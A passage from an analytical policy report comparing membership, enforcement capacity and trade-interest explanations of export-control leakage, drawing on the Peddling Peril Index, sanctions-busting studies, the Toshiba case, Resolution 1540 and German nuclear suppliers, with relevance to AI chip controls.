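Effective controls can make deterrence harder because they make the goods scarce, which raises the price a banned buyer will pay. If the markup rises from 50% to 100%, the chance of punishment needed for deterrence returns to 20%, even with the larger penalty.

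These thresholds also affect statistical studies of enforcement and leakage. With a penalty of twice the value, increasing the chance of punishment from 3% to 10% would deter none of the three traders in the table. Increasing it from 10% to 20% would deter two of them. A study of states that all punish fewer than one smuggler in ten might therefore find that enforcement makes little difference, even though higher levels of enforcement would make a large one.

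A 20% chance of punishment is hard to reach because enforcement has to succeed at several stages. Suppose a state detects 40% of violations, identifies the person responsible in half of those cases, and wins a conviction or settlement in half of the cases where it has a suspect. The chance of punishment is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. The trader with a 50% markup still makes an average of $250,000 per shipment, even though a 40% detection rate is probably higher than most customs services achieve.

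A fine also deters only those who can pay it. If the trader works through a shell company with $100,000 in the bank, the company can lose only $100,000, however large the statutory fine, and the required chance of punishment rises to 83%. Seizing the chips as well lowers it to 31%, because the trader loses the $1 million they cost. Seizure imposes that loss even if nobody can find the bank account. Prison can also deter the owner of an empty company, and the Act allows sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations.

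In the formula, a harsh penalty can make up for a low chance of punishment. If agencies punish only 1% of violations, a fine of 49.5 times the transaction's value could deter the same trader. But criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, which suggests that raising the maximum penalty is a poor substitute for catching more smugglers. Much of that research concerns individuals and ordinary crime, so it may not fully apply to trading companies.

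Certainty of punishment is also particularly hard to achieve for export offences. There is usually no victim to call the police, the goods often look like ordinary industrial products, and the paperwork may be in order. If the chance of punishment is very low, deterrence may be weak even in countries with severe penalties.

Some violators do not make this calculation. A small engineering firm may not know that its pump is on a control list, in which case a visit from a licensing official may do more good than a larger fine. A salesman paid on commission may make a sale even though the risk of a penalty makes it a bad one for his company. And someone who supports the buyer's weapons programme may be willing to lose money. The threat of punishment does little to deter such a person, so the authorities have to stop the goods.

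### Enforcing American law abroad

The chance of punishment also depends on where the smuggler is. American controls still apply after goods leave the United States, and they sometimes cover goods made abroad with American technology. A trader can therefore break American law without visiting the country, but American prosecutors need to have him in custody before they can try him.

The cases of two Chinese traders show how much enforcement depends on getting custody of the suspect. Sihai Cheng supplied American-made pressure sensors to Iran's nuclear programme. British police arrested him on a trip to Britain in 2014, and he was extradited to the United States, where a court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2016. American prosecutors also charged Li Fangwei in 2014 over a business that supplied Iran's missile programme, but he stayed in China, where they could not have him arrested.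 A trader in China can therefore reduce his chance of prison considerably by not travelling to countries that might extradite him.

Extradition also depends on the other country's law. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, a ranking of national trade controls, that extradition treaties require "dual criminality", meaning the conduct must be an offence in both countries. A country that has not adopted the American control on a chip may therefore be unable to extradite a smuggler for exporting it. Prosecutors may still be able to use a related charge, such as fraud, if the smuggler lied to a supplier. But American enforcement abroad works best where other governments have similar laws, so it cannot fully replace their cooperation.

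The United States can also impose costs on a foreign company without arresting anyone. When BIS adds a company to its Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American rules. Suppose a manufacturer earns $20 million a year from products that contain American parts and expects a listing to last five years. A listing would cost it about $100 million, so even a 1% chance of being listed is an expected loss of $1 million, which outweighs a gain of $500,000 from one illegal sale.

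A trading company registered last month has much less to lose, because its owner can register another under a new name and carry on. The Entity List should therefore deter established manufacturers much better than it deters intermediaries who specialise in diversion.

### How the Peddling Peril Index measures capacity

Testing the enforcement view requires a measure of capacity that covers many countries. The most ambitious public attempt to provide one is the Peddling Peril Index, produced by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit. The institute gives 200 countries, territories and other entities a total score out of 1,300, based on 104 indicators that mainly concern nuclear-related trade.

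| Part of the index | Maximum points | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 58% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 400 | 30% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 400 | 42% |

Proliferation financing means raising or moving money for weapons programmes. The average total is 579 points, and France has the highest score, at 1,083.

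States earn 63% of the available points for legislation but only 42% for enforcement, as one would expect if passing a law is easier than making companies obey it. However, the two percentages are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how demanding each part's indicators are. Legislation also has gaps, since Albright and colleagues found that only 76 countries had export control laws that met their standard for comprehensiveness.

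The researchers chose the weights by judgement. They gave international commitment few points because that category covers which agreements a state has joined and not how it performs. This choice is reasonable for people who think enforcement matters more, but it also means the weights are not evidence for the enforcement view.

Most of the information comes from public sources. For legislation, the team started from the tables in which the UN committee for Resolution 1540 records each state's laws, and checked the entries against the original texts where it could. It also interviewed experts, who provided information on more than 60 countries. It did not visit all 200 countries or send them questionnaires. It had to drop some useful indicators, such as the ability of domestic intelligence agencies to detect trafficking networks, because governments keep the information secret.

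This is a particular problem for the enforcement score. None of the 23 indicators that can earn a state points in this part of the index counts inspections, seizures or prosecutions. They include outside ratings of corruption and criminal investigations, the legal authority to run undercover operations, and participation in foreign training. Some are loose substitutes for what the team wanted to measure. For example, the team could not systematically find out whether companies can voluntarily report their own export violations, so it looked at whether they can voluntarily report tax errors and gave this indicator a low weight.

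The enforcement score also gives states points for belonging to Interpol, the Arms Trade Treaty and a customs convention. Interpol membership is worth 10 of the 215 raw points for enforcement, which the index scales up to 400, so it adds about 19 points to the final score. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main nuclear supplier regime, is worth 15 of the 230 raw points for international commitment, which the index scales down to 100, so it adds about 6.5 points, roughly a third as much. The Interpol points hardly affect the ranking, because 193 of the 200 entities are members. But a researcher who used the enforcement score to compare capacity with membership would be using a measure of capacity that partly counts membership.

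A more serious problem is that some indicators record violations. A country gets no points on one of them if a single company or person there appears on certain American or European sanctions and screening lists. Countries also lose points for their part in breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, and China lost the most, 35 raw points. If researchers find that low scorers have more violations, this is partly because violations lowered their scores. Researchers would need to remove these indicators before testing whether capacity predicts leakage.

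Expert judgement adds some further uncertainty. In 2019 the team deducted points from about two dozen countries that the United States and the European Union had sanctioned, and it kept those deductions in the 2023/2024 edition. About half were less than 10 points in the final score. The larger ones affected countries such as Belarus, China and Russia.

Despite these problems, the index is useful for separating capacity from regime membership. Singapore belongs to none of the four supplier regimes, yet it ranks fifth, with 1,041 points, ahead of Germany and Japan. A state can evidently build much of a control system without joining. But determining whether Singapore leaks less than a low-scoring member would require an independent measure of leakage. Albright and colleagues warn that even the leading scores do not mean that a country's controls are adequate.

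### Three allies with the same control lists

Another approach is to compare a few similar countries in more detail. *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor 2016), a doctoral dissertation, studied exports to China from the United States, Britain and Japan between 1998 and 2015. All three belong to the four supplier regimes and have very similar control lists. If membership determined behaviour, their practice should be similar too.

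In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement unanimously agreed to control surveillance technology, after discovering that Western systems had contributed to repression during the Arab Spring. The European Union and Japan applied the new controls in 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security invited public comments, and companies including Google and Microsoft objected that the rule would harm security research. By mid-2016 the United States still had not applied the control and planned to renegotiate it. Enforcement capacity had little to do with this delay, since the United States did not yet have a rule to enforce.

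The countries also differ in how they define an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, American law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. Japan bases its rule on residence, so a foreigner who works for a company in Japan counts as a resident. Britain has no such rule for conversations and demonstrations.

For the statistical comparison, Pryor chose tariff codes for encryption equipment, navigation equipment, thermal imaging, chemicals that can be used to make weapons, and telescopic rifle sights. Combined exports to China in these categories grew from $219 million in 1998 to $1.76 billion in 2015, before adjusting for inflation. British exports tended to rise throughout the period, while American and Japanese exports levelled off and then declined slightly. China's share of American and Japanese sodium cyanide exports fell,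 but its share of thermal imaging exports rose for all three countries.

Pryor then looked for explanations but reached no firm conclusion. The United States and Japan, which saw China as a potential military threat, exported less of the technologies with the most direct military uses, but Britain did not show this pattern. Dependence on trade and the size of the industry concerned had no clear effect. Pryor also expected exports to be lower where the defence ministry had more say over licences, but the data did not support this. Pryor scored the ministry's involvement as low in Japan, medium in Britain and high in the United States, and with only one score per country, the data could hardly have separated the ministry's effect from other differences between the three.

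Another important limitation is that the data record the value of trade, not licensing decisions. Many of the goods under each tariff code need no licence. For thermal imaging, the code available for Britain and Japan had less than a 5% likelihood of matching a controlled item, so most of that trade may have been harmless. Exports of controlled goods may also have been fully licensed. A rise in British exports could therefore reflect British policy, Chinese demand or a change in the mix of products rather than leakage.

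The dissertation is still evidence against a simple version of the membership view, since it shows allies in the same regimes applying a common decision differently. But it also gives little support to the enforcement view. All three countries have capable agencies and score above 1,000 points in the Peddling Peril Index. If membership and capacity are both high in all three, neither can easily explain why the countries differ.

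Even licensing staff are hard to count. Japan told the US government that it issued about 10,000 individual licences a year. GAO counted 30 licensing officers there, or about 333 licences per officer, but Pryor puts the number of officers at about 100 once regional offices are included, or about 100 licences each. Britain's 47 officers approved 9,936 licences in 2008, or about 211 each. Relative to the number of licences, Britain was therefore much better staffed than Japan by GAO's count but much worse staffed by Pryor's.

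### What Japan changed after the Toshiba case

Japan's own history provides a better test, because its enforcement changed while it remained a member of CoCom, which it had joined in 1952. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had got Japanese officials to approve the sale by describing the machines as a simpler model.

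The common list covered the machines as intended, but enforcement failed when officials accepted a false description of them. The officials did not discover this themselves. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom. Without his report, the sale might never have appeared in any record of violations.

The eventual fine of about $15,000 was also far too small to deter. If, for illustration, the profit on the sale was only $1 million, the fine would deter the seller only if the chance of punishment was above 98%. The United States then imposed sanctions on Toshiba, which cost the company much more.

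According to Pryor, Japan's controls were somewhat lax until the case became public in 1987. The government then amended its basic trade law, increased the penalties and required companies to set up internal compliance programmes for checking their own exports. In 1989 it established the Center for Information on Security Trade Control, a non-governmental body that advises companies and universities and passes their requests for reform to the government. In the deterrence condition, higher penalties increase *F*, and checks inside companies should increase *p* because more employees can notice a false description.

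The foreign ministry wanted the reform to give it a larger role in licensing so that security concerns would carry more weight. The trade ministry resisted, and the compromise allowed it to consult the foreign ministry while keeping control. The China specialist Tomoo Marukawa, whose history of the system Pryor draws on, thinks this explains why economic aims have often outweighed security in Japanese export controls.

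Japan nevertheless became very careful about machine tools. In 2014 an official described to Pryor frequent complaints from Japanese companies that their government refuses them licences to supply Chinese factories that already buy European machines. Companies have an obvious interest in making this complaint, and refusals are only indirect evidence about leakage. If the complaint is accurate, it also shows that strictness by one state alone does not stop these factories from getting machine tools, because European companies fill the orders.

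CoCom membership alone cannot explain the change, since Japan was a member before and after. But membership may have contributed, because Japan had broken a commitment to its allies, which gave the United States a stronger reason to complain than it would have had against an outsider. An agreement can therefore improve enforcement by giving other governments grounds to demand it, even if joining changes little at first. There is no good estimate of how many controlled machines left Japan illegally before and after 1987, so the case is stronger evidence that enforcement improved than that illegal exports fell.

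### Capacity that goes unused

The main objection to the enforcement view is that a government may have the means to stop illegal exports and choose not to use them. Japan before 1987 was rich and had a capable civil service, so it could have introduced stricter controls much earlier than it did. It introduced them after a scandal had damaged its relations with the United States, its most important ally. Pryor cites research suggesting that Japan's commitment to CoCom owed more to its economic relationship with the United States than to fears for its own security.

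A state's willingness to enforce can matter more than its capacity. Suppose one state could punish 40% of violations but pursues only a quarter of those cases, because the others would embarrass important companies. It therefore punishes 10% of violations. A second state could punish only 25% but pursues every case. If smuggled goods sell at a 50% markup and the penalty is twice their value, the deterrence condition implies that smuggling is profitable in the first state but not in the second, even though any index of capacity would rank the first state higher.

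Albright and colleagues try to allow for this by deducting points from 41 countries whose governments were unable or unwilling to enforce trade controls. But the same deduction covers governments that have lost territory to armed groups and governments that are complicit in illegal exports. Training and scanners might help governments that have lost territory, but complicit ones may already have all the equipment they need. The deduction also misses some important cases. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates all became routes for restricted goods bound for Russia, yet they score high among the index's transshipment countries.

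A government can undo even a completed prosecution. The index has a further deduction for governments that release people convicted of export violations in exchange for hostages held by Iran, though no country incurred it in the 2023/2024 edition. A government may have good humanitarian reasons for such an exchange, but it frees a smuggler after investigators, prosecutors and judges have done everything that enforcement capacity can do.

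## The view that trade exposure and political interest explain both

A government that leaves its enforcement capacity unused may be protecting a profitable trade, or it may not mind who gets the goods. Supporters of the third view think that a country's trade and its government's political allegiances explain most of what others credit to agreements or inspectors. A government that fears the banned buyer and sells it little will join the agreement, pay for inspectors and stop the goods, while one whose ports depend on re-exports to that buyer may sign the same agreement and buy the same scanners but use them on other cargo.

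Trade interests can explain why states join treaties. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made nuclear assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center. A state that wanted a reactor therefore had a reason to join the NPT whatever it thought of the treaty's aims. Interests can also explain capacity. China tightened its export controls partly to obtain Western technology, and Japan reformed its own after a scandal had damaged relations with its most important ally. If the same interests produce membership, capacity and low leakage, the three will tend to occur together even if neither membership nor capacity reduces leakage.

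### How suppliers choose their customers

Hospitals use a machine called a lithotripter to break up kidney stones, and its high-precision switch can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq bought several of these machines and tried to buy 120 extra switches as spare parts. Germany authorised the export of the machines, but the spare parts never arrived. Politics can influence how officials judge a buyer like this.

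Fuhrmann (2008), in *Exporting Mass Destruction?*, studied how the United States made such judgements, using data on its licensed dual-use exports to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. He theorised that governments promote this trade with countries they are tied to by security guarantees and restrict it with countries that threaten them. Democracy in the importing country had a significant positive effect on exports. Acquiring or seeking weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily reduce a country's access to the goods, even though a main purpose of the controls is to deny such countries access.

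All the exports in this study came from the United States, so differences in exporting countries' treaty membership or enforcement agencies cannot explain why some buyers got more than others. This is good evidence that politics affects where controlled goods go. However, the exports were licensed, so they reflect US policy rather than leakage.

Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in civilian nuclear cooperation. In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he argued that suppliers use this cooperation to keep alliances strong and to help countries that can counterbalance the suppliers' enemies. Military alliances and shared enemies made cooperation more likely, while militarised conflict made it less likely. States pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to receive it.

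The theory did not predict French, Italian and Brazilian cooperation with Iraq between 1974 and 1980, which suggested that suppliers might have been courting oil producers. Fuhrmann tested this explanation and found no statistically significant support for it.

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) collected data on sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with weapon design or with plants that make weapons-grade material. Providing this help is a more serious decision than selling a reactor. He found that the supplier's strategic position mattered most, and found no support for explanations that emphasise economic motives.

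Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, an article adapted from a talk on his book, explains the reasoning. A nuclear weapon protects its owner from invasion, so its spread mainly harms states that could otherwise invade or credibly threaten the new owner. A state too weak to do either loses much less, and may gain if the weapon constrains a stronger rival. Three predictions follow:

- A state is less likely to help a country over which it can project military power.
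- It is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy.
- It is less likely to help anyone if it depends on a superpower for protection, because superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere.

France's help for Israel between 1959 and 1965 fits the first prediction, since France had little prospect of invading Israel. Soviet help for China's weapons programme in the late 1950s fits less well, because the Soviet Union was much stronger than China. The theory can still explain this help as support for an ally against the United States, but a theory with several strategic motives can explain many cases this way. Cases of sensitive assistance are also rare, so reclassifying even a few could change the results.

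One of Kroenig's findings favours the membership view. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a summary of his research, reports that in data covering 1951 to 2000, parties to the NPT were less likely to supply sensitive assistance. The selection effect may explain part of this difference, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a version of the third view in which agreements have no influence.

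### Allies that trade with sanctioned states

The United Arab Emirates had strong political reasons to help the United States isolate Iran. According to Early (2009), in *Trading with Sanctioned States*, Iran annexed two Emirati islands in 1992, and the Emirates signed a defence pact with the United States in 1994. Yet the Emirates became the most widely acknowledged of Iran's sanctions-busters, meaning countries that increase their trade with a state under sanctions. Early presents evidence that this trade included re-exported American goods.

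To find out whether this was unusual, Early examined 102 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2000. He fitted a gravity model to pairs of countries unaffected by the sanctions. He then used it to estimate how much each third country would have traded with the sanctioned state if there had been no sanctions. Actual trade was below the estimate in 60% of observations, above it in 33% and equal to it in 7%.

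A defence pact with the United States had opposite effects depending on how much a country traded with the sanctioned state. If *s* is the sanctioned state's share of the third country's total trade, Early's estimates imply that the pact changed annual trade between the two, in millions of dollars, by about

−54 + 12,511*s*.

For a country that did no trade with the sanctioned state, a pact therefore reduced trade by about $54 million relative to the prediction. The effect turned positive once the share passed about 0.4%, and at 5% the pact added about $570 million. Early argues that allies support sanctions when they lose little by doing so. When the trade is valuable, they expect the United States to tolerate it to protect the alliance, and firms move their business to allied countries for the same reason. Early (2012), in *Alliances and Trade with Sanctioned States*, also concluded from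 96 episodes that the allies whose support matters most tend to bust the sanctions.

These results cover all trade, legal and illegal, so they are best read as evidence of how willing governments are to support another state's restrictions.

Another problem is that Early's gravity model does not include alliances. If American allies traded more with the countries concerned even before the sanctions, the model would underestimate their normal trade and count the difference as sanctions-busting. *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting* (Golub 2020) corrects for this by comparing the effect of a pact in years with and without sanctions, using data on 122 episodes between 1950 and 2006.

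Golub found extra trade by American allies after the Cold War but not during it. He estimated that, for a country that did 1% of its trade with the target, an American defence pact raised total trade with the target by 24% without sanctions and 42% with them. For exports to the target, the figures were 17% and 49%. Exports are the part of trade most relevant to export controls, so these estimates support Early's argument for the period after the Cold War.

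Other results count against simple versions of the third view, because neither trade dependence nor friendship with the target was enough to predict which countries would replace the lost trade. Countries that depended more on trade with the target did not increase that trade significantly under sanctions unless they also had an American defence pact. The target's own allies did not increase their trade with it either, and during the Cold War they traded less with it than usual.

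Early and Kroenig seem to disagree about whether profit or strategy matters more. Early finds that commercial interests often override security ties, whereas Kroenig finds little role for commerce. This is probably partly because they study different decisions. A government has to decide to give another state a plant for making weapons-grade material, and ministers can weigh the military consequences. Ordinary trade consists of thousands of decisions by firms, which go ahead unless a government acts to stop them. Diversion of AI chips is more like ordinary trade, because traders can do it without help from the state where they operate.

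### A model of leakage

The third view does not require enforcement to be useless. A simple model can include exposure, capacity and willingness together:

leakage = exposure × share attempted × (1 − capacity × willingness).

The share attempted is the fraction of the exposed goods that traffickers try to divert. Capacity is the fraction of those attempts that the state could intercept with full effort, and willingness is the fraction of that capacity it uses for this control. Multiplying capacity by willingness gives the chance that an attempt is intercepted.

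The figures in the table are illustrative. They compare a busy trading hub with a country that has weak enforcement and handles few chips.

| | Hub | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips handled | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share attempted | 10% | 10% |
| Capacity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Willingness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of interception | 30% | 5% |
| Chips leaked | 7,000 | 95 |
| Leakage as a share of chips handled | 7% | 9.5% |

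The hub has six times the enforcement capacity of the weak state, yet it leaks about 74 times as many chips. If the hub had only the weak state's capacity, it would leak 9,500 chips. Its better enforcement stops 2,500 of them, far more than the weak state leaks in total. A researcher who plotted capacity against leakage for countries like these would find that states with more capacity leak more, and might wrongly conclude that enforcement is useless or even harmful.

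Dividing leakage by exposure removes much of this distortion, as the last row shows. A raw comparison of regime members with outsiders needs the same correction, because members include most large makers of advanced equipment. Members' greater exposure makes agreements look less effective than they are, while the selection effect makes them look more effective.

The leakage rate is better for judging how well a country enforces a control, but the number of leaked chips should matter more to an official deciding where to send a few inspectors. Raising the weak state's capacity to the hub's level would stop only 25 chips from leaking, whereas raising the hub's willingness from 0.5 to 0.8 would stop 1,800.

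Capacity and willingness multiply each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. If the hub's government had no interest in the control, all 10,000 attempts would succeed however good its scanners were. Willingness can differ between controls in the same country. A government may pursue nuclear smugglers vigorously but ignore a chip control that it considers an American attempt to hold back a competitor. A single national score for enforcement cannot reflect this difference.

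The model treats exposure and attempts as fixed, but both can respond to enforcement. If interception becomes likely enough to make smuggling unprofitable, attempts will fall. Traffickers may also change routes. Suppose half of the hub's 10,000 attempts move to the weak state. The hub's leakage falls from 7,000 to 3,500, which would look like a success in a study of the hub alone. But the weak state's leakage rises from 95 to 4,845, so the total increases from 7,095 to 8,345.

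Trade exposure is partly a result of enforcement. Good courts, banks and ports can attract lawful trade in controlled goods, while strict inspections can drive illegal trade elsewhere. Treaty membership may also increase exposure by making it easier to import advanced products. Adjusting for current trade could therefore remove part of the effect a study is meant to measure, so it is safer to use trade figures from before a reform.

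### What each view predicts

The three views often lead to the same predictions because many rich allied countries are regime members with capable agencies and a shared interest in many controls. The predictions differ more in the four situations below. Those for the third view are about leakage relative to exposure, except where the table mentions volume.

| Situation | Membership view | Enforcement view | Exposure and interest view |
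|---|---|---|---|
| Equal obligations, unequal capacity | Similar leakage | The abler state leaks less | The abler state leaks less only if it uses its capacity, and may leak more in volume if it handles more goods |
| High capacity outside the regimes | More leakage than from a similar member | About as little leakage as from a capable member | Low leakage if the government supports the control, high if it does not |
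| High capacity under a government that does not share the control's aim | Low leakage if an agreement covers the goods and the state belongs to it | Low leakage | High leakage if banned buyers want goods that the country handles |
| Goods that never cross a customs border | Low leakage only if an agreement changes how holders protect the goods | Customs makes little difference, while security and investigation at the source matter | Leakage depends on who holds the goods, who wants them and whether the holder wants to protect them |

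The most useful test case is a capable government that opposes the control, because the enforcement view predicts low leakage and the third view predicts high leakage. If the state has also accepted an obligation that covers the goods, the membership view predicts low leakage too. A country's trade volume is a poor measure of exposure for goods that never cross a customs border, such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which a thief can copy over a network.

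American sanctions on Iran show that a government's position may not determine whether its companies comply. After the United States reimposed the sanctions in 2018, the European Union adopted its Blocking Statute, which instructs European companies not to follow them. Britain, France and Germany were associated with Instex, a system for trading with Iran despite the sanctions. These governments had capable agencies and did not share the American policy's aim, so the third view would predict substantial trade. But Golub, writing during the dispute, expected Instex to have extremely limited practical effects. The United States had threatened to punish companies that used it. In the model, such a threat lowers the share attempted even if the local government's willingness to enforce is zero.

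### Measuring interest before the outcome is known

Critics can object that no outcome could prove the third view wrong. If Emirati firms sell to Iran, an analyst can say that the government valued the trade, and if they stop, that it valued its American alliance more. Every government has some interest in selling and some interest in pleasing its partners, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can always find an interest that fits. This does not help an official predict which country will next let controlled goods through.

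The answer is to measure interests before the control takes effect. Early partly did this. He used each country's trade share from the previous year, so that a rise in sanctions-busting would not itself appear as trade dependence. He used other researchers' datasets for defence pacts and long-running rivalries. His hypotheses were also testable, and one of the seven failed. He expected democracies to increase their trade with other democracies that were under sanctions, but found no such effect.

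For a new chip control, analysts could record how many of the chips each country imported and re-exported in the previous year, and how much of its trade was with the banned destination. They could also record whether its government had a defence pact with the state that introduced the control, a dispute with the destination, or its own restrictions on similar goods. A government's support for the control itself is more informative than a general alliance, but analysts should record it before they see any leakage. If prosecutions are part of the outcome, past failures to prosecute should not also count as evidence that a government is unwilling to enforce the control.

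Analysts also need a rule for how much trade outweighs an alliance, because they cannot predict compliance from conflicting interests without one. In 1994 the Emirates' pact with the United States and dispute with Iran gave them reasons to comply, but their trade gave them a reason not to. Early's regression provides a threshold of about 0.4% of total trade, although Golub's results suggest that it would not have held during the Cold War.

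Even when measures are chosen in advance, results can depend heavily on the model. In 2009 Early found that militarised disputes with the target increased trade under sanctions and that sanctions-busting became less common after the Cold War. According to Golub, Early's 2012 article reported the opposite on both points. The finding about allies held in both studies, which makes it more credible than the others.

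Compliance also needs an independent measure. In *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, Starks built a dataset of illicit technology transfers from export violation cases that governments had published. It is useful for tracing routes, but the number of recorded cases also depends on how willing each government is to pursue and publish them. Trade data avoid some of this problem. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* uses global trade in dual-use goods to look for countries that change their behaviour without waiting for a direct threat. It argues that American sanctions on one country show others what the United States wants and what leverage it has.

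Leverage is one interest that researchers can test. If weaker countries complied because they feared the United States, American power should have reduced their trade with sanctioned states by more than usual while sanctions were in force. Golub found no such effect in either period. After the Cold War, countries that were weak relative to the United States traded more with sanctioned states than they normally did. Fear may still make countries comply with controls on dual-use goods, which make up a small part of total trade and get closer American attention, but a supporter of the third view would need data on those goods to show it.

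## Nuclear controls: how far states under the same obligations comply

Resolution 1540 has placed the same basic obligations on every member of the United Nations since 2004, so nuclear exports are a good test of whether obligations alone produce compliance. If obligations alone determined behaviour, states would by now have similar laws and, relative to how much they trade, similar leakage of controlled goods.

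States with the same obligations on nuclear exports have very different laws. Leakage of controlled goods is harder to compare, and most of the evidence on it comes from a few countries whose companies were caught supplying foreign weapons programmes.

### What Resolution 1540 has changed

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a longer-running worry that manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge. The Arms Control Association points out that the supplier regimes could not address this problem alone once more countries made and traded strategic technology, because countries outside the regimes with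 weak controls could undermine everyone else's.

A Security Council committee monitors what states have done. It breaks governments' reports down into indicators in a matrix for each country, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Progress was slow at first. By 2011, 24 states had not sent even an initial report, and most states had still taken no measures to meet some of their obligations, according to the Arms Control Association. In its 2011 report to the UN Security Council, the committee noted that many states continued to ask for help.

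The committee's 2016 review found that states had adopted 48% of the measures the resolution calls for. Bryan Early reports this figure in a chapter of Pryor and Fujii's *Strategic Trade Controls in Southeast Asia* (2021). He adds that implementation had improved steadily since 2011, but that countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia tended to have done less. He also observes that many governments have laws they do not fully enforce.

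A worldwide average like this is a poor measure of leakage because it counts every state equally. Suppose ten of the 193 UN members make most of the goods that a nuclear programme needs. If those ten raised their implementation from 50% to 90%, the world average would rise by only about two percentage points. The same improvement in the other 183 states would raise it by about 38 points, though it would affect far less of the dangerous trade.

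The Peddling Peril Index uses a more specific standard, which requires a country to have an export control law that covers both nuclear goods and the related dual-use items. Albright and colleagues report that 76 countries met this standard in the 2023/2024 edition and that Morocco was the only newcomer since 2021. Average scores rose in every part of the index, but 121 of the 200 countries and territories still received less than half of the available points.

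Some states also have comprehensive laws without belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Even if all 48 NSG members are among the 76 countries with such laws, at least 28 of those countries are outside the group. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a comprehensive law but is not a member, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018).

Hardly any government publishes how it enforces its export control law. In a survey of 180 states that had reported to the committee, only ten had provisions for regular public reporting of violations, according to Thompson (2015), in *Enduring Challenges of the Strategic Trade Control Regime*. Estonia publishes an annual total of offences, which was 43 in one report. Thompson suggests that few others do the same because a government would have to spend money collecting figures that make it look ineffective or corrupt.

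### Which states adopt the controls

*Complying by Denying*, a 2011 article by Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early, Cale Horne and Johannes Karreth, is the best-known study of why states adopt these laws. It is usually cited for the finding that capacity matters. Early cites it in a later chapter when he says that limited resources hamper many developing countries, and Thompson draws on it to explain why the Emirates succeeded where most states without controls had not. The article concerns the development of export controls, so it can help explain why states have these laws but cannot show whether the laws are effective.

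Thompson's account of the Emirates also gives self-interest a large role. In less than a decade, the country went from having no trade controls to having one of the most robust systems in its region. It had the money and officials to do this, but he thinks it was not motivated by concern about proliferation. As a major transit port, it risked losing a great deal of Western business if it did nothing. A country with little high-tech trade does not face that risk, and Thompson calls the controls a sinkhole for its limited resources.

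Whether controls reduce a country's trade therefore matters to governments that have not adopted them. Pryor and Fujii report that earlier studies found no negative effect, though some had poor data or methods. Participants at a 2020 seminar for officials and researchers from the region thought that controls affected developing countries' economies mainly through their high-tech imports and access to Western markets. But many governments in Southeast Asia remained suspicious of the controls, partly because they had seen export controls used for coercion and feared that controls could be used to deny them technology.

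*Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, provides a wider statistical test. It uses regressions on repeated observations of all UN members from 2006 to 2015 to find which country characteristics go with fuller implementation. Richer states had implemented more, as the capacity explanation predicts. Implementation was also fuller among members of a multilateral export control regime, parties to nonproliferation treaties, recipients of foreign aid, and states that had weapons-relevant industries or served as transit hubs.

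These results give some support to all three views. The association with regime membership is the hardest to interpret, because the selection effect could produce it even if joining changed nothing. The link with weapons-relevant industries is more encouraging, since countries with those industries have something to control.

The dissertation also found that states of particular concern, including transit hubs and states with large stocks of weapons or related materials, had implemented a larger share of the obligations relevant to them than the world as a whole. It concludes that the world is safer than in 2004. That may be true, but it does not follow from counts of laws and other measures, because traffickers may still be able to bribe customs officers.

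Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, tested whether respect for the rule of law predicts implementation of Resolution 1540 and a broader measure of nonproliferation compliance. Both outcomes were strongly related to the rule of law and to how well other countries in the same region complied. The regional result could mean that governments copy their neighbours, or that neighbours receive the same foreign assistance and have the same trading partners.

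Conroy's model badly predicted compliance in the three countries he then examined in detail. He expected low to medium compliance from Argentina and South Africa, but both scored high and well above their regions. He expected high compliance from Malaysia, which scored low. A plausible explanation for the first two is that they had more to gain from strict laws than their neighbours did. Both had given up sensitive weapons-related programmes by the early 1990s and wanted foreign suppliers to trust them again.

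South Africa and Malaysia are especially useful cases because companies in both countries made equipment for Libya's secret nuclear programme. A good score for legislation evidently does not rule out a serious violation, and West Germany had already shown that a capable government does not either.

### German suppliers before and after 1990

West Germany was one of the seven founders of the NSG in 1975, and it joined the NPT the same year. It helped found the Australia Group in 1985 and the missile regime in 1987. It also had a well-trained civil service and reliable courts. Yet its companies and engineers supplied weapons programmes in Pakistan, Iraq and Libya.

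Between 1977 and 1980 the German engineer Albrecht Migule shipped Pakistan a plant for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin to enrich uranium. A German court gave him a suspended sentence in 1985. Later in the 1980s the German company Neue Technologien sold Pakistan tritium, which can increase the yield of a nuclear weapon, and equipment for handling it.

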